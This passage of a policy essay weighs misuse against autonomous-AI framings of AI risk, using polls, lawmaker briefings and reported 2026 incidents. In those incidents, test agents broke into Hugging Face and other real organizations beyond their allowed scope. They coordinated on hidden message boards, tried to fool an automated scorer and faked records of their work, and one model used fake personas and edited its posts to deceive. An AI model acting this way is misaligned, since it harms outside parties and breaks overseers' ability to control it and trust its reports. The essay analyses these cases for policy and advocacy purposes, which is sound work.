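The comparison seems to have led people to rank the dangers. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but less so than nuclear war, can sensibly disagree with a sentence that appears to equate them. The researchers did not test a version without the comparison, so the comparison may have won over more people than it lost. An advocate who wants to keep it could name a specific similarity, such as the need for international inspection, without claiming that the two technologies are equally dangerous.

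Of those who disagreed, about 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, 22 percent said it was not a threat yet, and 9 percent said people would stay in control. Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction. Some of those who said people would stay in control may have been politely saying the same thing, but the 3 percent figure gives little support to advocates who avoid talking about autonomous AI because they expect to be laughed at.

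When asked what could cause human extinction, people think of weapons much more readily than AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause it in the next 100 years. It estimates that 58 percent of the public would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, and 25 percent cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9 percent would name AI. When YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2023, 17 percent picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but not name it because they worry about looking silly.

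An advocate who warns of AI-made plagues can therefore build on a fear that more than a third of people already have, while one who warns of a takeover has little existing fear to build on. People also mention misuse when they talk about AI itself. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave, in their own words, were that it gives false information, that bad actors can use it maliciously, and that it is under too little control and regulation. The last reason may include some worry about autonomous AI, but "control" could just as well mean government rules.

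### Did fear of losing control fall?

Accounts conflict on what a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public opinion on AI, found about public concern over losing control of AI. One says that concern fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years, which would seriously weaken the case for the autonomous-AI framing. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey as one of several showing that concern held steady at around 60 percent.

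The figures most likely differ because the two polls put different questions to different people. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The other poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite is the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned in 2023. It covered nine countries, including Canada, Italy and Japan, which Seismic left out. The gap between the two polls may therefore reflect differences between countries instead of a change in opinion.

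The form of the question can matter even more. In another poll from 2023, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, 34 percent of Britons named humans losing control of AI as one of its greatest risks to society, behind job losses at 45 percent. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) found that 19 percent of 5,098 adults thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction and 54 percent thought it unlikely. The same person could say she was concerned about losing control when asked directly, leave it off a short list of the greatest risks, and think extinction unlikely. Switching from the direct question to the short list could therefore lower the figure from the sixties to the thirties without anyone changing their mind.

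The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the report on the survey, does not mention a fall in concern about losing control. The 60 percent it highlights is for concern about AI replacing human relationships, slightly above the 57 percent for mass unemployment. The fall from 67 to 36 percent and the steady 60 percent both combine different polls, so advocates should not present the fall as a trend, and the steady figure is not firmly established either. Most people probably say they are concerned about loss of control when asked, but few put it near the top of their worries.

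Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which are a rough guide to attention. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until Adam Raine's suicide was in the news. Both the searches and the polls predate public reports of models breaking out of a test.

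### A trial that would separate the two framings

None of these studies isolates the choice between misuse and autonomous AI. A trial that did so would describe the same harm to everyone and change only its cause. The imaginary hospital break-in would work well. Half the participants would read the version with the criminal and half the version with the billing contractor. Both versions would have the same stolen records, speaker, length, tone and proposed law.

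The size of the harm makes the October 2025 result hard to interpret, so the trial should vary that too. Some participants would read about the hospital, and others about an engineered disease that kills millions. In one version of the disease story, a terrorist directs the AI. In the other, the AI releases the disease in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. This makes four versions in all, plus a control group that reads about something unrelated. If autonomous AI does as well as misuse in the hospital story but much worse in the disease story, advocates should talk about smaller incidents. If it does worse in both, the problem is presenting the AI itself as the culprit.

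Researchers would need perhaps five wordings of each version, so that one clumsy sentence would not skew the results. They would also have to invent the stories or disguise real ones, because real cases, such as the extortion campaign that used Claude Code and the break-in at Hugging Face, differ in too many other ways, and some participants would recognize them.

Participants should then be able to take a real action, such as signing a petition or emailing their representative. In two large experiments on how well AI models persuade people, the models raised petition signing by about 20 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that changes in attitudes were correlated with changes in behavior. A trial that only asked people how worried they were could therefore favor a message that is less effective at getting them to act.

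The questions about policy should separate laws by what they protect against. Account checks and refusal training mainly stop people from misusing a system. Tests for whether a model evades shutdown, and monitoring of internal deployment, mainly guard against the system itself. Mandatory incident reports help with both. If the criminal version gets more signatures and its readers support shutdown tests as strongly as everyone else, leading with misuse would do little harm, at least with the public. If its readers sign more petitions but care less about shutdown tests than the control group does, then Soares is right about what advocates give up for the extra support. Researchers should also ask people about the danger they did not read about, to test directly whether misuse crowds out autonomous AI.

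Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a quarter of participants sign the petition, as in Britain, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between the two causes, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people they need for each cause is about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,270

The 1.96 comes from the chosen significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Each cause appears in two of the four versions, so each version needs about 1,635 readers. A control group of the same size brings the total to about 8,200, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a three-point difference in the effect of the cause between the hospital and the disease would take about four times as many.

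A second stage could test the tactics that advocates disagree about. A month later, the same speaker would warn some of the people who had read about misuse about autonomous AI. If they took this warning more seriously than people hearing from the speaker for the first time, talking about misuse first would have earned the speaker some credibility. Before the second warning, researchers would tell a random half of the returning group that the speaker had always feared autonomous AI more and had chosen not to say so. Another group would have heard an open version from the start, in which the speaker spends most of the time on misuse but says in one sentence that autonomous AI is the greater worry. Comparing how far each group trusts the speaker would show how much trust the speaker loses when people learn of the concealment, and whether that one sentence is enough to prevent the loss.

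## Whether lawmakers believe warnings about autonomous AI

Records kept by ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, suggest that lawmakers mind the subject less than cautious advocates expect. Then, in the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organizations during tests, so lawmakers had actual incidents to consider as well as warnings.

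### Briefings in Britain and America

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three publicly backed the group's campaign, acknowledging the concern that AI could drive humanity extinct and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

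García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of these parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from asking ChatGPT for help with simple tasks like writing a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Some people thought a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developer. Only this last belief owes much to science fiction. More often, the difficulty was that the AI people had used seemed too weak to threaten anyone.

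The briefers dealt with this by citing people with more authority. An adviser who says that AI could cause extinction has to prove it, and García Martínez admits to lacking the standing to do that alone. So the briefers quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and showed parliamentarians the list of signatories. They explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and let the parliamentarians read the other names, which included Bill Gates. They waited until after this to explain how developers build AI systems and why they understand them so poorly. On loss of control, they could cite Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had told the 2025 Munich Security Conference that risks might come "from the models themselves". If a listener suspected the chief executives of hyping their products, the briefers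 replied that Hinton had left Google to speak out and that some company employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity.

Even this blunt campaign doesn't open with a machine takeover. García Martínez thinks talk of AI escaping containment seems abrupt without some groundwork, and the briefings lasted 45 minutes. An advocate with ten minutes could show the list of names but would struggle to get through the explanation.

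Andrea (2026), who testified to the Canadian Parliament for ControlAI, reports that more than 110 British lawmakers had backed the campaign by January 2026, about half of those the group had briefed. Only a third of the first 70 lawmakers briefed had signed, so either well over half of the later ones did or some of the first 70 signed after more contact. By March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. ControlAI reports over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, but doesn't report how many members endorsed anything afterwards. The American figures therefore show that the group can get meetings, but not that anyone believed its warnings.

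### What a signature is worth

Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI reduced this selection bias by writing to people with no known interest in AI and following up persistently, and García Martínez was surprised by how many agreed to meet. But the House of Commons alone has 650 members, so 110 supporters from all the British legislatures is a small minority, and the figures don't measure the views of people who never replied.

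Signing also commits nobody to a vote or to spending money. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing stupid, so ControlAI counts public support instead of compliments. Signing does carry some political risk, because a rival can quote a politician's signature on a warning about extinction. Fear of such embarrassment is a large part of the case for talking about bioweapons instead. The signatures are good evidence that British politicians can take up the subject without feeling foolish, but weak evidence of what they would give up to act on it. For steps that demand more than a signature, Andrea can point to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

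ControlAI's choice of words may have helped. Andrea describes the supporters as recognizing superintelligence as a "national security threat", and wants governments to restrain it with the kinds of inspections and sanctions they use against nuclear proliferation. The language of national security gives the autonomous-AI framing some of the advantages of the misuse framing, because governments have ministries for national security and listeners can picture an enemy. But a lawmaker could agree that superintelligence is a security threat, conclude that the threat is China getting it first, and want their own country to hurry. The amendment is harder to misread this way because it describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

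All 110 lawmakers signed before the summer of 2026. They were responding to an argument and a list of famous names. At the time, there was no public case of an AI agent breaking out of a test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI first disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it thought they were looking for the answers to a hacking test. Two longer accounts published on August 26 added that the agents had been communicating with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had begun leaving one another messages in a shared software store in May, although the company had not enabled them to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July test. Their *Brief independent investigation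 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board of this kind, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method, and most attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

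Anyone who blames the system can point to the instructions, which told each agent to use a specific weakness in a specific program. Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under questionable pretenses. But at the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

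The case against the company is equally good. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what this meant, and testing resumed within days. OpenAI also had monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running them on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own training may have reinforced the behavior, which makes it harder to separate the system's fault from the company's.

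One can also blame the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of those 198 were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI had also run the agents without the protections that customers get. When it later put them in the same setup as the public ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

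OpenAI largely accepted all three explanations. It called the models' actions misaligned, admitted to missing safeguards and slow escalation, and described the incident as a "warning shot". Accepting all three seems right, because they answer different questions. The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, and the missing monitors explain why nobody stopped them. Neither explains why the agents went so far, or why so many carried on after noting that they shouldn't.

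### Anthropic's change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. The software around the test is called a harness, and Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

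By September Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January, and had largely withdrawn this verdict. It now saw two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It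 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A third model had stopped by itself when it realized that its target was real, which Anthropic found encouraging in July, but it continued in most reruns.

A critic of the company could add that the two victims it had contacted by July had noticed nothing, and that the January case went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The tests' internet access therefore explains how the models reached real victims, while the reruns are the best evidence that a better-behaved model would have left them alone.

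### The British government's test

A careless company is harder to blame for what happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because AISI is a government body that exists to find such dangers. In July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

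AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters and failed to tell the agents what was off limits. In some runs, its instructions had also made the challenge look impossible. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI urged caution in interpreting so few events, but wrote that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting.

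Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If the runs were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The test was faulty for both models, so the fault can't be the whole explanation.

AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. UK AISI still insists in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that tests must prevent harm whether or not the models behave well.

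The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the whole series was a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were. That is a fair suspicion about companies, but AISI has no model to sell, and its account of its own mistakes did not make it look good.

### The account that officials adopted

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI with a letter to Sam Altman on September 9, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that he gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after OpenAI detected the behavior. Hawley also wrote of "AI models going rogue", and Kapko's *Hawley probes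 OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that he used recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. He blamed the company while presenting the disobedient system as the cause, much as John Sherman advises campaigners to do.

Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate inquiries, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes as a sign of growing concern in Washington that AI programs might escape human control. The idea that the breach was just the result of a badly designed test seems to have had little appeal. That is understandable, since accepting it would leave senators with only the test's engineers to question.

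Bernie Sanders went further than Hawley. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that Sanders was planning a bill to ban companies from developing superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. He had also invited colleagues to a closed briefing with Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. A ban on superintelligence makes sense only to someone who thinks the technology itself is dangerous, because a careless company or a bad test would call for a narrower remedy.

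However, both men were already concerned before the incidents. Hawley had written a bill with Richard Blumenthal that defined loss of control, and Sanders had talked at length about extinction in March. Ted Cruz is better evidence of a change, since he had earlier objected that regulation would put the United States behind China. By September he was working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune.

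Unnamed sources told Semafor that the main motive for the Klobuchar bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If they were right, an insider's warning did more to prompt the bill than the attacks did. This fits ControlAI's experience with famous names. Someone who gives up a job to speak is also harder to accuse of hype than the chief executives whose warnings did not move conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups. But Coxon resigned within weeks of the longer reports on Hugging Face, and senators who had just read about agents attacking a company may have been readier to listen to him.

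Outside Congress, officials mostly focused on the companies. Australia considered criminal charges against OpenAI, and six companies agreed to outside audits under a voluntary White House accord in late September. OpenAI also lobbied for rules, emailing congressional offices on the day of Hawley's letter to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Misuse remained on the agenda too. In November, Senator Maggie Hassan warned about terrorists.

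An advocate who raised loss of control in Washington that autumn was repeating what senators of both parties had already put in writing. Advocates' old fear that raising the subject will end the meeting seems out of date, at least for now.

### How long incidents persuade

Companies fix what went wrong after an incident, so a legislator may reasonably ask whether the danger has passed. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. OpenAI now monitors the kinds of tests that went wrong in July. An advocate can answer that 30 percent is still a lot, and that the problem extends beyond a few weeks of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied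 users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

That answer would sound weaker after a year with few reported incidents, even if agents had only become harder to catch. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and left people plenty of evidence. Yet about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. If agents used the same skills to mislead their developers, advocates would have fewer incidents to tell Congress about when the warning mattered most.

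Accounts of an incident can also change after an advocate has cited them. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its explanation from a faulty test to misalignment, and OpenAI's first explanation of what its models were trying to do turned out to be incomplete. Someone who had told a senator in July that the models broke in to steal the answers would have had to correct this in August. The correction is small, but an already suspicious staffer might remember it. The arguments ControlAI used before the incidents don't have this weakness, so dropping them would be unwise.

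### From reckless agents to lasting goals

The full autonomous-AI framing is about systems with goals of their own. Anthropic found no evidence in its four cases of any goal beyond the assigned task, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete the challenge. A legislator could accept every fact about these incidents and still decide that AI is a tool that pursues its tasks too aggressively and needs better containment.

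The Hugging Face attack is more troubling. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. Others accepted near-certain failure on their own task to run an experiment for their "peers". One handed its notes to a newer agent with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others, so the project continued after the agent that started it had stopped. When OpenAI's repairs erased one message board, agents in new runs built another within days. The rebuilding looks more like a habit from training than a surviving plan, but a habit that returns after every repair would also be hard to control.

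Even so, almost everything these agents did stemmed from the goal of getting a passing score, and there is no evidence that they had any goals after the test ended. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

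An advocate can truthfully tell a senator that capable agents sometimes break rules to finish a job, and that at least one lied to strangers. She still needs an argument that a system could come to resist shutdown. She might say that developers want agents to work for months with little supervision, and that an agent on such a long task has a reason to avoid anyone who could stop it, just as these agents had a reason to fool the scorer. This is plausible, but the senator can still reject it, as senators could reject Stuart Russell's reasoning in 2023. But Russell first had to persuade them that software might do harm nobody had asked for, and an advocate can now cite OpenAI's own report for that.

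## Which policies follow from each framing

A senator who leaves the ten-minute meeting worried about terrorists using chatbots might write a bill that requires models to refuse dangerous requests, makes companies check who their customers are, and stops people from downloading models without safeguards. The bill could do all this well and still, as Soares fears, contain nothing about a system that causes harm nobody asked for. Even a senator who isn't hostile to alignment research has no particular reason to fund it if they think of AI as a weapon in the wrong hands.

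This objection to the misuse framing fits some measures much better than others.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on the danger from autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and filters | Stop many users from getting dangerous help | Block some harmful actions, but let innocent-looking tasks through |
| Customer checks | Keep out known criminals and make others easier to trace | Almost none, since an honest customer's agent can also misbehave |
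| Limits on open weights | Stop people from downloading a model and removing its safeguards | Leave fewer copies that nobody can recall, but do not affect the developer's own copy |
| Chip export controls | Slow hostile states, but matter less for small groups that use other people's models | Slow some developers abroad and none at home |
| Protection of model weights | Keeps thieves from getting a copy they can strip of safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, if the protection also limits the model's own access |
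| Oversight of internal deployment | Catches employees who misuse a model | Catches a model that misbehaves before release |
| Alignment research | Mixed, since a more obedient system also obeys a tyrant | Addresses the cause |
| Limits on training | Delay new uplift, along with useful products | Delay systems that people may be unable to control, and give researchers time |

A bill that required only filters and customer checks would almost completely bear out Soares's objection. Adding protection for model weights would help somewhat against both misuse and autonomous AI, whichever danger the bill's sponsors feared.

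Policies meant to prevent misuse can also reduce the danger from autonomous AI, but how much they do so depends on the details. Someone who fears foreign hackers will protect a model's weights from outsiders, but may see no harm in letting the model itself use the servers that hold them when it works as a programmer inside the company. Someone who fears the model would restrict that access too. Similarly, a senator worried about China wants to keep chips out of China, while one worried about loss of control would also want to know what American companies are training on their own chips. So advocates who rely on misuse policies to address both dangers can't leave the details to people who have heard only about misuse.

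### Refusing bad users

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a pathogen 1,000 times, in different words, and it refuses every time. They have learned a good deal about how it would respond to a terrorist, but very little about what it will do when it lacks a password it needs for a permitted task. The agent in the imaginary hospital break-in could pass this test and still break into the hospital for the billing contractor later the same day.

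Refusal also seems to be fairly separate from the rest of a model's behavior. The "abliterated" models that researchers showed to Congress no longer refused, but they could still plan an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, raises the wider worry that training a model to produce acceptable outputs may change it only superficially. A model that behaved well only when it expected somebody to check would get the same test results as one that always behaved well.

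Still, the safeguards applied to customers do restrain autonomous behavior to some extent, as OpenAI found when it added them to the models behind the Hugging Face attack. Much of the monitoring software is also the same for both dangers, as Richard Ngo points out in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. But it works only where it is switched on, and a law that required monitoring only of customers would not have covered OpenAI's July tests.

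### Release, training and the time between

Before a model is released, only the developer's employees and people who steal it can misuse it. Public release is therefore a sensible checkpoint for anyone worried about misuse. The developer has until then to prepare its safeguards, and a regulator can test them on the finished product.

A system that may act on its own can do harm before its public release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during internal deployment. Someone who takes this danger seriously will want safety checks before a company trains a more capable model and before its staff start using it.

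Dario Amodei's announcement of November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties misuse and loss of control to different stages of a developer's work. Amodei writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them, while whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

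Anthropic held models back at three stages. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

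Amodei gave two main reasons for delaying pretraining, in a paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He wanted to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment. Better security mainly guards against theft, so even the delay to training was partly about misuse. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that customers kept the models they already had, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety projects.

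These distinctions are easy to lose. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's separate remarks about release and internal use. But the article opens by reporting that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, and describes the six weeks as time to strengthen that model's safeguards. A reader would think a finished model was waiting for better filters, but the six weeks applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. If a cybersecurity reporter can confuse the two, a legislator who already thinks of AI danger as misuse probably will too.

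Amodei also wants laws that apply before release. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. The government could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Fear of terrorists is an unlikely reason for this last rule, since it restricts what a company does with a model that terrorists may not be able to use.

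Amodei led with misuse in 2023, but that didn't stop him from proposing controls on training later. A senator who remembered only his warning about biology might not have reached the same proposals. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had asked for something similar without mentioning terrorists. They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

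A measure can apply at the right stage and still be weak. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to study the waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that the 14-day version, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied throughout. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how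 much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help much.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei is open to a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but he prefers to block new models until their safety and security catch up with their capabilities, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the cap because blocking requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to keep those judgments from being contested. This seems a bigger problem for autonomous AI than for misuse, because it is easier to measure how much a model helps an attacker than to estimate the chance that it will turn against its developer. Regulators could enforce a cap on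 computing power without estimating that chance.

### Staying ahead of hostile states

When the misuser is a foreign government, the obvious response is to build the weapon first. Amodei makes a version of this argument against stopping AI development altogether: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A legislator who accepts it may come to see limits on training, and even safety tests, as helping China.

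The argument for racing assumes that the winner will control what it builds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that superintelligence "would not be a mere tool" and might not stay under its developer's control. If nobody can control it, the United States gains nothing by finishing six months before China. Racing also makes loss of control more likely. The fastest route to superintelligence is probably to let AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight, which Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a plausible way to lose control.

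Few people are certain that control is impossible, though, so a weaker form of the racing argument survives. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrated it with numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is about an 80 percent chance of things going right if it develops AI quickly, and only about 60 percent if a competitor does. It would then have reason not to stop alone, even if it were very worried about losing control. But hurrying to stay ahead can lower the 80 percent, because it leaves the company less time for testing and pushes its competitors to hurry too. If the company's own chance of success fell below 60 percent as a result, it would have no reason to stay ahead. Every company in the race can also believe that it is more careful than its competitors, so all of them could use this argument to justify racing.

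Lifland shares the concern about China but would act on it differently. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

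Chip export controls suit both framings. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports three bills on chips and argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But a lead gained through export controls only gives a country time, which it can use to work on alignment or to get further ahead. Someone who fears only what China would do with AI has little reason to choose alignment.

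The misuse framing can support cooperation with China rather than a race, since a disease engineered by terrorists would threaten Beijing as much as Washington. Loss of control gives rivals a similar common interest. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even allies would have good reason to object to a project that might escape its makers' control.

### Nuclear tools for a weapon that may act by itself

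Advocates who compare AI to nuclear weapons also suggest the policies used to control those weapons. Governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, deter their use, verify agreements and ban tests. They designed all of these policies for a weapon that stays where its owners put it until somebody gives an order.

Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon, and the materials for making it, from new owners. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling chips, guarding model weights, limiting open weights and checking customers. These measures work well for keeping dangerous systems from terrorists. They do less to prevent a system from escaping control, because the first to escape would most likely belong to a company that already has the chips, and non-proliferation leaves such companies with their systems, just as it leaves nuclear states with their weapons. Having fewer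 developers does still reduce the number that could make such a mistake.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so it needs an opponent with something to lose. An AI system acting on its own has no cities, and nobody can be sure what it would count as a loss. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing to deter governments instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and end with strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program rather than to the Cold War threat of retaliation. Rivals would not need to know whether the danger would come from the system or its owners, because successful sabotage would stop the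 project either way.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states can't be expected to do nothing while a rival builds superintelligence, but argues that the threat of intervention would probably not stop the rival. Deterrence needs a red line that the rival can't avoid crossing and that outsiders can see. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. Companies also approach the line gradually, as models take over more of the research, so other states might never find a clear moment to act.

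MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a developer, who could restart a sabotaged training run from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Delay may not be enough to deter a government that thinks the prize is permanent security and the alternative is domination by its rival. The rival might then have to threaten attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be far more dangerous.

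Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state would have to spend heavily to protect its project from sabotage, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. They say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

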